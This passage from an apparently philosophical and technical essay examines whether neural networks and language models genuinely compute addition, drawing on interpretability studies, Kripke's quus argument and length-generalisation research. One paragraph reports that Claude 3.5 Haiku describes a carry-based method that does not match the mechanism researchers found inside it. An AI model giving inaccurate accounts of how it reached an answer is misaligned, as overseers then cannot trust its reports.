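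The follow-up's networks had more layers, and their training included many more long carries. Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. The rule that Quirke and colleagues found in them labels each column "carry" if its digits add up to 10 or more, "no carry" if they add up to 8 or less, and "uncertain" if they add up to 9. An uncertain column then takes its label from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the units column is labelled "carry", so the tens and hundreds become "carry" as well, and the answer is 1003. The rule is correct for numbers of any length.

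Finding a correct rule in a network doesn't prove that the network is always correct, because it may not follow the rule exactly. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the parts they had mapped in a five-digit network and replaced the other parts' activations with averages, the network retained 94% of its accuracy. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen parts retained none. This is strong evidence that the mapped parts account for most of the network's accuracy, but the 6% loss means the map can't establish an error rate of one in a million. Refuting a capability claim can be easier than proving it from the mechanism, which requires accounting for everything that affects the answer. Showing that the network lacks one piece of information it needs may be enough to refute the claim.

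In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) used internal evidence to predict the mistakes of two language models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They trained probes on the models' activations just before the first digit of a three-digit answer was written. The probes predicted the units digit less than 24% of the time and the tens digit notably better. Baeumel and colleagues proposed that the models check only one column for a carry and guess when that column adds up to 9. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so a model that ignored the units couldn't tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Baeumel and colleagues then tested the models on five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The models struggled with the two sets in which the tens added up to 9 and did well on the others.

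The proposal fits the models' overall accuracy less well than Baeumel and colleagues say. They calculate that a model that worked this way would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. A total of 9 comes up for 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so a model that guessed in those cases would be right about 95% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0% in two versions of the test, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. Gemma, at least, probably uses some information about the units. The proposal is right about which sums are difficult, but it doesn't show that the models have to guess on them.

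### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Tests can miss rare faults in other tasks too. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that gives all seven columns the same probability, whatever the state of the board, still suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

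Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained transformers on lists of directions, each starting with an origin and a destination and continuing with turns such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Both almost always chose a legal next turn, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The percentage of routes that remained valid was:

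| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Both models can give directions if the domain is ordinary trips, but the shortest-route model can't if the domain includes trips on which a tenth of the turns are detours. Vafa and colleagues established this from the models' outputs alone.

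They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that, internally, the models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk model. They could reliably read the taxi's current position from the activations for 99.6% of intersections. To check whether the model used this information, they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when the edit used a random intersection.

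The model made these mistakes mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. The correct signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in the training data but 5.4% of those in the test Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

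The unedited model's wrong turns refute the claim that it gives valid routes after frequent detours, and the map does not change that. The map does show that a muddled set of routes does not imply a muddled map. Outputs do not determine the mechanism, just as a finite sample of them does not determine the function. For the shortest-route model, the internal evidence supports Vafa and colleagues, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections.

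### Whether a machine can determine an infinite function

Kripke would deny that looking inside a machine settles which function it computes. Addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but any machine will wear out after a finite number of sums. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of quus called skaddition, which equals addition for all numbers small enough for a person to add in a lifetime and otherwise gives 5. Everything the person could ever do fits both functions. Nobody knows how the person would behave with a bigger brain and a longer life, so we can't settle the question by saying that they would then give the right sum.

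Mistakes raise another difficulty. If a machine answers 10 to 6 + 5, an engineer may say that it adds but has malfunctioned. Kripke's sceptic would reply that this assumes the machine was supposed to add, and that 10 might be the right value of the function it actually computes.

Kripke seems to be right that finite behaviour can't settle which infinite function a machine computes. A mechanism that handles only eight-digit numbers can't show whether the machine computes addition or a function that differs from it only for longer numbers. But most capability claims about networks can specify a finite domain, and within that domain the mechanism can rule out quus. Malfunctions are also easier to identify in networks than in most machines. A network's weights, together with the rules for running them, determine an output for every permitted input, so if a faulty chip produces a different output,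 an engineer can detect the error by running the same weights on another computer.

Someone who claims that a network adds is using addition as the standard, and by that standard 10 is the wrong answer to 6 + 5. Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes "adds" mean addition. But that question is just as much a problem for someone who judges the network only by its outputs, so it gives no special support to the immunity thesis.

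### One device, two functions

Another objection is that knowing the mechanism may not reveal which function a system computes, because one mechanism can compute two. Shagrir's electronic gate, for example, computes OR or AND depending on whether a high voltage means "true" or "false". Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) argue in *The indeterminacy of computation* that such cases are common. Of the functions that take five true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output, only one in 65,536 stays the same when "true" and "false" are swapped in both the inputs and the output.

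There are other ways to get two functions from one device besides swapping the labels. Fresco and colleagues adapt another example from Shagrir, a device with three voltage ranges. Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and every other combination gives a medium output. The device computes OR if medium counts as "true" along with high, and AND if medium counts as "false" along with low. A box that adds voltages also multiplies numbers if the voltages stand for their logarithms, because log a + log b = log ab.

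Written sums avoid this problem because everyone already agrees on the labels. Even relabelling the digits couldn't make the network that checks only four columns correct. It gets the single-digit sums right, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and no consistent exchange of the ten digits preserves them all. Its answer of 75,300,003 to 51,238,246 + 24,161,757 is therefore still wrong.

Signals inside a network or a brain can still be labelled in more than one way. Fresco and colleagues discuss a neuron that helps locusts detect approaching objects. It adds its inputs, but if those inputs are logarithms, it can also be described as multiplying. They recommend studying the neighbouring structures to decide which description explains the locust's behaviour. Indeterminacy is therefore a reason to collect more evidence about mechanism rather than disregard such evidence.

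### Refutation and prediction

If a capability claim is only about outputs, as premise 1 says, only wrong outputs can make it false. A finding about mechanism can therefore refute the claim only if it implies that the system gives wrong answers in the domain more often than the claim permits. That implication is usually a prediction about inputs that nobody has tested.

Premise 3 says that only inputs and outputs can settle whether a system computes the function. This confuses what makes a claim false with how people can find out that it is false. A structural engineer can learn from a bridge's drawings that it won't hold a 50-tonne lorry, even though it is the bridge giving way that would make the claim "it holds 50 tonnes" false. Findings about mechanism can likewise refute a claim about what a system computes, though a defender of the immunity thesis might conclude that only outputs can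 do so and that the mechanism is just a guide to where to look.

The prediction also needn't specify a particular wrong answer. The researcher who compared the two eight-digit sums could know that the network gets at least one of them wrong without knowing which.

Once a researcher has a particular sum in mind, it makes sense to run it, since the account of the mechanism may be incomplete. A wrong answer alone refutes a claim of perfect accuracy. It doesn't refute a claim that permits one error in 10,000, because a single mistake is little evidence of how common mistakes are. For the network that checks four columns, the researcher can calculate from the circuit that the error rate is 1.8 in 10,000, which is above the permitted rate.

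## How language models add: heuristics, helices and parallel paths

Researchers can often describe in a few steps how a network trained only on sums works. General language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods look much messier. Researchers have found large collections of partial rules inside several of them, such as "the answer ends in 5" and "the answer is near 92". Whether such a model really adds depends on what the rules produce together, which numbers they cover and how often the result is wrong.

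The sums in this section are short, and the models answer them immediately, without a chain of thought.

### Following 36 + 59 through a model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 without any obvious carrying step. Researchers traced the sum by looking for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property of the input or the answer. The main steps are:

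1. Some features register that the first number ends in 6 and is roughly 36. Others register that the second number ends in 9 and is roughly 60.
2. On one path, a feature that responds to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" raises the scores of answers ending in 5. It works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.
3. On a parallel path, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" raises the scores of answers near 92.
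4. The two paths combine, and 95 gets the highest score because it ends in 5 and is close to 92.

Neither path can add by itself, but combining them can give the exact sum. Suppose a method always gets the last digit of the sum right, and its estimate of the sum is off by less than 5. Any other number with the same last digit is at least 10 away from the true sum, so it is more than 5 away from the estimate. The true sum is therefore always the closest number to the estimate that has the right last digit. If the last digit is right but the estimate is off by more than 5, the answer is wrong by a multiple of 10. For example, if the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, this method would give 85 instead of 95, because 85 is closer to 89.

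The researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the same tens digit as before but the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The two-path description is therefore a good but incomplete approximation.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replies that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People usually explain such a sum this way, but the researchers found a different method inside the model. The mistaken explanation doesn't make 95 wrong, so it doesn't refute the claim that Haiku can add, but it does count against the claim that Haiku can report how it calculates. Checking the model's explanation requires evidence about its internals, because the correct explanation depends on the mechanism.

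### Thousands of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such rules in four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B. Their prompts contained only two numbers from 0 to 300, an operator and an equals sign, and they used activation patching to find which components affected the answer. In Llama 3-8B, an addition circuit made up of the MLPs and only six attention heads kept 97% of the model's support for the right answer. The main heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, and MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

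The researchers selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 neurons for addition. They plotted how strongly each one responded to every pair of numbers and compared the plots with several types of rule:

- A range rule responds when one of the numbers or the answer lies in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
- A remainder rule responds when a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder, for example when it is even.
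- A digit rule responds to a pattern such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- An equality rule responds when the two numbers are the same.

The researchers found that 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. The match could be loose, because a rule only had to cover 60% of the prompts that most activated the neuron. Some neurons directly raise the scores of suitable answers, and others pass information to later layers. For 226 − 68, a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 slightly raises the score of 158, and other neurons raise it further.

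Ablation showed that the model uses these neurons. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Accuracy on the problems the rule applied to didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3-70B.

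Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". They are right to rule out simple memorisation, because there are 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, and the 3,200 neurons couldn't cover them by storing one sum each. A large enough set of partial rules might itself be an algorithm, so it is harder to decide whether the models use one.

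### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same kind of calculation more tidily. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number a with a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term places the number on a line. Each value of T places it on a circle, which the numbers go round once every T steps. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. The models have four circles sharing one line.

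To check whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for the first number with the formula's nine values, scaled and combined. This restored 86% as much support for the right answer as patching in the real activations did. A polynomial with the same number of terms restored only 37% as much.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models then use the clock algorithm, which small networks also learn for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into scores for possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would combine the helices, so this central step remains a hypothesis.

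On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. The other circles work in the same way. If each circle gives a possible answer c the clock algorithm's score, cos(2π(95 − c)/T), and all four count equally, the results are:

| Possible answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
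|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| **95** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **4.00** |
| 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, so the model needs the line to distinguish them. Apart from 195, the numbers most easily confused with 95 are 85 and 105, because they differ from it on only one circle, the largest. A small error in reading the helix should therefore make the answer wrong by ten much more often than by one.

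GPT-J's mistakes fit this prediction. It got 19.5% of the sums wrong. More than half of its wrong answers were numbers, of which 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J was failing to carry. If it were, the answers that were ten too low should have come mainly from sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more, but they didn't. A method with no carrying step could easily make such mistakes on sums with or without a carry.

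The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that takes input from the circle with period 10 can respond when the answer ends in 5, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a digit rule. The largest circle and the line give the rough size of the answer. But some rules are harder to explain this way. A neuron that took input only from the circle with period 100 couldn't pick out answers from 150 to 180, because it would also respond to answers from 50 to 80. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method.

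Results from these models may not apply to current ones, which are much larger. Models that read numbers one digit at a time need further steps to combine the digits, and both research teams warn that such models may use different methods.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

In the studies of addition, the heuristics usually support the same answer. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied a task in which they often conflict. They asked seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. For two quantities with numerals r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> and units of size s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, the right answer depends on the sign of

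M = (log r<sub>1</sub> − log r<sub>2</sub>) + (log s<sub>1</sub> − log s<sub>2</sub>)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first bracket is 1.96 because 110 is much larger than 1.2. The second is −2 because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. M is therefore −0.04, which means 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when M was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, preferred each answer when comparing metric lengths. For close comparisons, M explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while two simple cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76%. These cues can't reliably give the right answer. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger numeral favors 110 cm and the larger unit favors 1.2 m, and neither cue shows how much larger the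 numeral or unit is.

The researchers define a heuristic as a cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if a model relied on it alone. Each bracket in the formula is a heuristic by this definition, but the two brackets sum to the correct rule, so a model that added their exact values would use only heuristics and never make a mistake. Errors come from reducing each bracket to "larger" or "smaller". The exact values explained only 6% of the variation in close comparisons, which suggests that the model relies mainly on the rough versions.

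Sasaki and colleagues replaced the model's internal signals for the two brackets with signals from other comparisons. The model's answers tended to change in the expected direction, which showed that they depend on these signals. But the expected answer came from the exact sum of the brackets, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses exact or rough values. They accept that exact and heuristic computation "may coexist within the same LM". When a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B wrote out its working, it often converted the units correctly.

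Knowing the mechanism helps predict errors. A model that relies on the two rough cues should struggle when the cues conflict and the quantities are nearly equal. Such errors count against the claim that the model can compare any two lengths reliably, but are compatible with the claim that it can do so when one is much longer than the other.

### From heuristics to "it does not add"

The discovery that a model adds with heuristics doesn't reveal how often it gets sums wrong. The two studies of addition reported these accuracies:

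| Model | Numbers from 0 to 99 | Numbers from 0 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 98.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3-8B | not tested | 97% |
| Llama 3-70B | not tested | 97% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because Kantamneni and Tegmark added a short introduction to each sum, such as an instruction to output only a number, and found that this helped considerably. But they tested all 10,000 sums in their range. If the permitted error rate is 5%, their results show that, with their prompt, Llama 3.1-8B can add numbers below 100 and GPT-J can't. Both models represent numbers on a helix, so finding a helix in a model doesn't show whether it can add to this standard.

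Nikankin and colleagues found the same general kind of mechanism, a bag of heuristics, in GPT-J and Llama 3-8B, although one got 23% of the sums right and the other got 97%. If using a bag of heuristics meant that a model does not add, then neither model would add. A sceptic could reply that 97% isn't good enough, since it leaves about 2,700 of the 90,601 sums wrong. That objection is reasonable if the claim permits fewer errors, but it rests on the model's outputs, not its mechanism.

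The findings about Llama 3-8B's mechanism don't by themselves show that the model fails on too many sums. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 arithmetic problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, although the researchers had expected them to have too few relevant rules. Those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This difference partly explains the mistakes but is too small to predict which problems the model will get wrong. The researchers also built their circuits using only problems the model answered correctly, so the circuits are better evidence of how the model succeeds than of how it fails.

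A trace of Haiku adding 36 + 59 explains one correct answer. To work out an error rate from the two paths, a researcher would need to know how often one path gets the last digit wrong and how often the other path's estimate is off by 5 or more. A finding that either error is common, and that nothing else in the model corrects it, would be good evidence against the claim that Haiku can add two-digit numbers.

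### When a set of heuristics is an algorithm

The philosopher Cameron Yetman raises a more general doubt about heuristics in *Representation in large language models* (2025). The paper is mainly about whether models have internal representations, states that stand for features of the world or of the input and help a system respond appropriately to them. Such representations should support robust behaviour, which still works when conditions change slightly. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who gets to school to collect children by always turning right. The rule may work from anywhere in her neighbourhood, but it could fail if a road were closed or she were in another city.

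BERT, an early language model, relied on a similar shortcut. It tended to judge that one sentence followed from another if the second contained all the words of the first. This rule works for many examples, but it also implies that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". On this basis, Yetman suggests that heuristics "do not explain modally robust task performance", meaning performance that would persist across a range of possible situations.

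Yetman immediately calls this "too quick". A heuristic can be robust in one environment and not in another, so its robustness depends on the task. A capability claim already allows for this qualification because it applies to a specific domain.

Yetman's examples are also single rules, and a set of rules can be reliable even if none of them is reliable alone. When children learn to add, one rule is to add the digits in each column and write down only the last digit of each total. Used alone, this rule gives the right answer only when no column adds up to 10 or more, which is true of 3,025 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. With a rule for carrying, the method is always right, and it is still an algorithm even though one of its rules usually fails alone.

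A set of heuristics therefore computes addition over a domain if, for every sum in the domain, the rules together favour the right answer and the system combines them so that this answer gets the highest score. A reliable last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 are enough if the system picks the number with that last digit that is closest to the estimate. If a claim permits some errors, the conditions only have to hold often enough to stay within the limit.

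The rules in a bag of heuristics have no fixed order, but that doesn't stop the bag from being an algorithm, since Marr's own example of the Fourier transform included a parallel optical method. A better objection than the lack of order is that the bag is only a list of patterns, and thousands of patterns explain less than one general rule would. Yetman values representations partly because they can give a unified explanation of behaviour in many situations. This is a good reason to look for a simpler description, such as the helix, but a model's answers can be correct even if the explanation of how it produces them is untidy.

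A heuristic can also work in more than one setting, and Haiku uses the same partial rule for a plain sum and for a date in a list of references. Its feature for "6 plus 9" responds when a text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can get the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

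Nikankin and colleagues seem to reserve "robust algorithm" for a method that would also work on much larger numbers. If so, their disagreement with someone who calls the bag of heuristics an algorithm is largely about the range of numbers the method must handle. The range matters for the two-path method because its estimate must be more precise, relative to the sum, as the numbers grow. An error of 5 is about 2.5% of the largest possible sum for two numbers below 100, but about one part in 40 million for two eight-digit numbers. Estimating that precisely is almost as hard as adding.

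## Failure on longer inputs: does a network that adds only short numbers compute addition?

A method that works for two-digit numbers may be useless for eight-digit ones, and many researchers treat longer numbers as the real test of whether a network can add. The argument is short:

1. Addition gives a value for every pair of whole numbers, however long they are.
2. The network gives correct sums up to the longest numbers in its training data and wrong sums beyond them.
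3. Therefore the network computes some other function, which matches addition only for short numbers.

Wei (2026) goes further in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, arguing that because addition has no exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that a model "has not learned the rule at all".

The three-step argument works against a claim that covers numbers of every length, but not against one limited to the trained lengths. It also doesn't show why the network fails. A child who knows how to add can still write a wrong sum by lining up two columns wrongly. Wei's conclusion is about the reason for the failure, so it needs more support.

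### The standard experiment

To test for length generalisation, researchers usually train a small network from scratch on problems up to a certain length and test it on longer ones. They count an answer as correct only if every digit is right. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) follows this pattern for binary addition, training on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and testing on numbers of 20 to 60. It notes that ordinary transformers still struggle with this task unless the input contains labels showing which digits belong together.

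Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, reported a typical early result. They trained networks to add numbers of up to five digits and compared two ways of encoding position. An absolute encoding gives each place in the input its own vector, while a relative encoding tells the attention heads how far apart two tokens are. All the networks were perfect at the trained lengths. On longer numbers, the six-layer transformers got these percentages of sums right, averaged over three training runs:

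| Position encoding | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |

Some decline is normal, because a longer answer has more digits to get wrong. At its per-digit error rate on 15-digit sums, the network with relative positions would have got about 96% of 20-digit sums right. It got 21.3% right, so the extra digits alone don't explain the decline.

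### Parity, sorting and copying

Other tasks have the same problem. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The training strings had 10 to 21 bits. The models did well at those lengths and poorly on longer strings, and model size made little difference.

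Networks handle longer inputs much better on some other tasks. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another, writing down every number in between. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Sorting also carried over to longer lists.

Whether networks could copy longer lists depended on whether the lists contained repeats. To copy a list without repeats, a network can search the original for the item it just wrote and then write the item that follows, which works at any length. In a list such as a, b, a, b, a, that item appears in several places, so the network has to keep track of its exact position. Networks trained on short lists with repeats failed on longer ones. On addition and parity, the networks did no better than chance once the problems were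 five tokens longer than the longest training examples.

### Predicting which tasks generalise

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues explain this pattern using RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can do. They defined a restricted version called RASP-L. A RASP-L program has no loops, and it can compare two positions or step to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions. Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if:

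1. a single transformer with fixed weights can do the task at every length,
2. a short RASP-L program can do the task, and
3. the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

The third condition matters even for easy tasks. Networks trained on counting sequences of only one length didn't generalise at all.

The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. If so, a network that fails on long sums may have learned a program simpler than addition that happens to work for short numbers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues offer this as a way to predict behaviour, but don't claim that the weights of trained networks resemble these programs. The conjecture was also hard to use for predicting failure, because failing to write a program doesn't prove that none exists.

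Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the idea precise enough for proofs. They used C-RASP, a language whose programs can count the earlier tokens that meet some condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing two counts. They proved that no C-RASP program can compute parity, even if it can also use limited information about position.

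Their main theorem is about an idealised learner that sees the correct answer for every input up to length n/2 and chooses a transformer that fits all of them with as few layers and heads, and as small weights, as it can. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for large enough n the chosen transformer will also be right on inputs up to length n.

Addition falls outside this guarantee. Adding zero to a number copies it, so a network that could add numbers of every length could also copy strings of digits of every length. Copying N digits requires information about all of them. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that in the kind of transformer their theorem covers, the amount of information needed from the first half of an input to process the second half grows only with the logarithm of N, which is too little to copy long enough numbers.

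Experiments supported the predictions. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to length 50 and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule), the networks generalised on the 13 that had C-RASP programs and failed on the four that provably did not. Results on eight algorithmic tasks, including copying with and without repeats, also matched the theory. But the researchers chose each network's settings partly by its accuracy at lengths up to 100, so only the longest tests were completely new.

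*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the theorem describes a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs under ideal conditions. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about one network trained in the usual way. It also covers only networks with absolute position encodings or none, so the success of relative encodings at 15 digits doesn't contradict it.

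Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, discuss an apparent counterexample. The task is to decide whether a string with at most 50 a's contains an even number of them. This limited parity task has a C-RASP program, yet transformers don't generalise on it. Zetzsche and colleagues answer that the number of training examples required may grow exponentially with the limit on a's, so a network might generalise only after an astronomical amount of training. This is plausible, but for this task they prove only an upper bound on the number of examples required, which doesn't show that a network needs that many.

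### Three diagnoses

These theories predict when a network will fail but don't identify what has gone wrong inside it. A network that adds numbers up to some length and fails on longer ones could be in any of three situations:

- It computes the wrong function. It applies one rule to all numbers, and that rule gives correct sums only for short ones.
- It computes the right function on a bounded domain. It has a working method for each of the first few columns and none for the columns after them.
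- It has the right procedure but faulty information about position. It can add the digits of any column, but in long numbers it picks out the wrong digits.

In all three situations, the network adds short numbers but not long ones. The diagnoses lead to different predictions about particular long sums and about what would fix the failure.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) gives a good example of a wrong function. Shintani trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums contain every combination of two digits, with and without an incoming carry, so training covered every single-column rule needed to add three-digit numbers. A network with ordinary absolute position encodings got 92% of these sums right, but fewer than one in a thousand when each number had an extra leading zero, as in 049 + 007. Training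 on both formats raised accuracy on the longer format to 44%.

The networks still got genuine three-digit sums wrong almost every time. Shintani found that they treated the hundreds digit of the answer as a signal that the tens column had produced a carry. This rule is correct for numbers below 100, because the hundreds digit of their sum is 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't. For 241 + 320, it gives a hundreds digit of 0 instead of 5. The rule is a naturally occurring version of quus, Kripke's function that matches addition only for small numbers.

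Extra training on familiar sums didn't change this. Training on examples chosen to correct the rule did, but it revealed mistakes in the lower digits. After several more rounds of targeted training, a larger network got 82% of the hardest three-digit sums right. Shintani's evidence comes from the outputs, the scores for each possible digit, and the attention patterns. It doesn't include a complete circuit.

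Anil and colleagues found another wrong function when they kept the input length constant and trained models to tell whether a string had an odd or even number of 1s. Every string had 30 bits, with between 10 and 20 of them 1s in training and between 1 and 30 in testing. Accuracy was 100% in the trained range and no better than chance outside it. When a string had far more 1s than 0s, or far more 0s than 1s, the models tended to give the same answer whether the count was odd or even. Training covered all 30 positions, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure.

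Jelassi and colleagues' networks with absolute positions look more like networks that compute addition over a bounded domain. They seemed to learn each digit of the answer separately during training, while networks with relative positions learned most of the digits together. On addition without carries, the networks with absolute positions usually got the five leftmost digits of a longer answer right, the places they had trained on.

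One of Jelassi and colleagues' results doesn't fit this diagnosis well. They trained a network with absolute positions to give only the last two digits of a sum, and it was right 99.5% of the time for six-digit numbers and 73.3% for ten-digit numbers. The numbers started at the left, so the last digits stood in places that had held only padding during training. The network could evidently use some digits in new places, and Jelassi and colleagues suggest that the main problem is the longer answer.

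The best evidence for faulty position information comes from Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They divide addition into finding the right digits and adding them to the carry. Networks trained on 10-digit numbers and tested on 11-digit numbers often added digits next to the correct ones. In 352 + 416, for example, the tens digit of the answer should be 5 + 1 = 6, but a network that used the 4 in place of the 1 would write 9, the correct sum of the wrong digits. When the researchers put each pair of digits side by side in the input, the mistakes moved to neighbouring places in the answer.

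### Whether repairs supply the missing algorithm

Researchers have found many ways to get networks to add numbers longer than those they were trained on. A defender of a network might say that these repairs remove an obstacle to using an ability it already had, while a sceptic might say that they supply the missing part of the algorithm. Most repairs before 2025 changed either the information about position or the order of the digits, and which view is right has to be decided separately for each kind of change.

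Labeling the digits can help a network keep track of position. With Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' index hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and matching letters show which digits belong in the same column. Abacus embeddings, from *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), give all the units digits one position vector, all the tens digits another, and so on. Position coupling, one of the methods reviewed in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), also gives related digits a shared position. A version of position coupling helps with parity when the network writes out its steps. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports much worse parity results on longer strings when more ordinary encodings replace it.

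A label for the tens column is the same whether the digit there is 4 or 9, so it can't contain any part of the answer, and the network still has to learn to add digits and handle carries. But adding also involves finding the right digits, and a program outside the network does some of that work by supplying the labels. A claim that the labelled system adds is therefore about the network and the labelling together, as with Mohsenvand's worksheet system.

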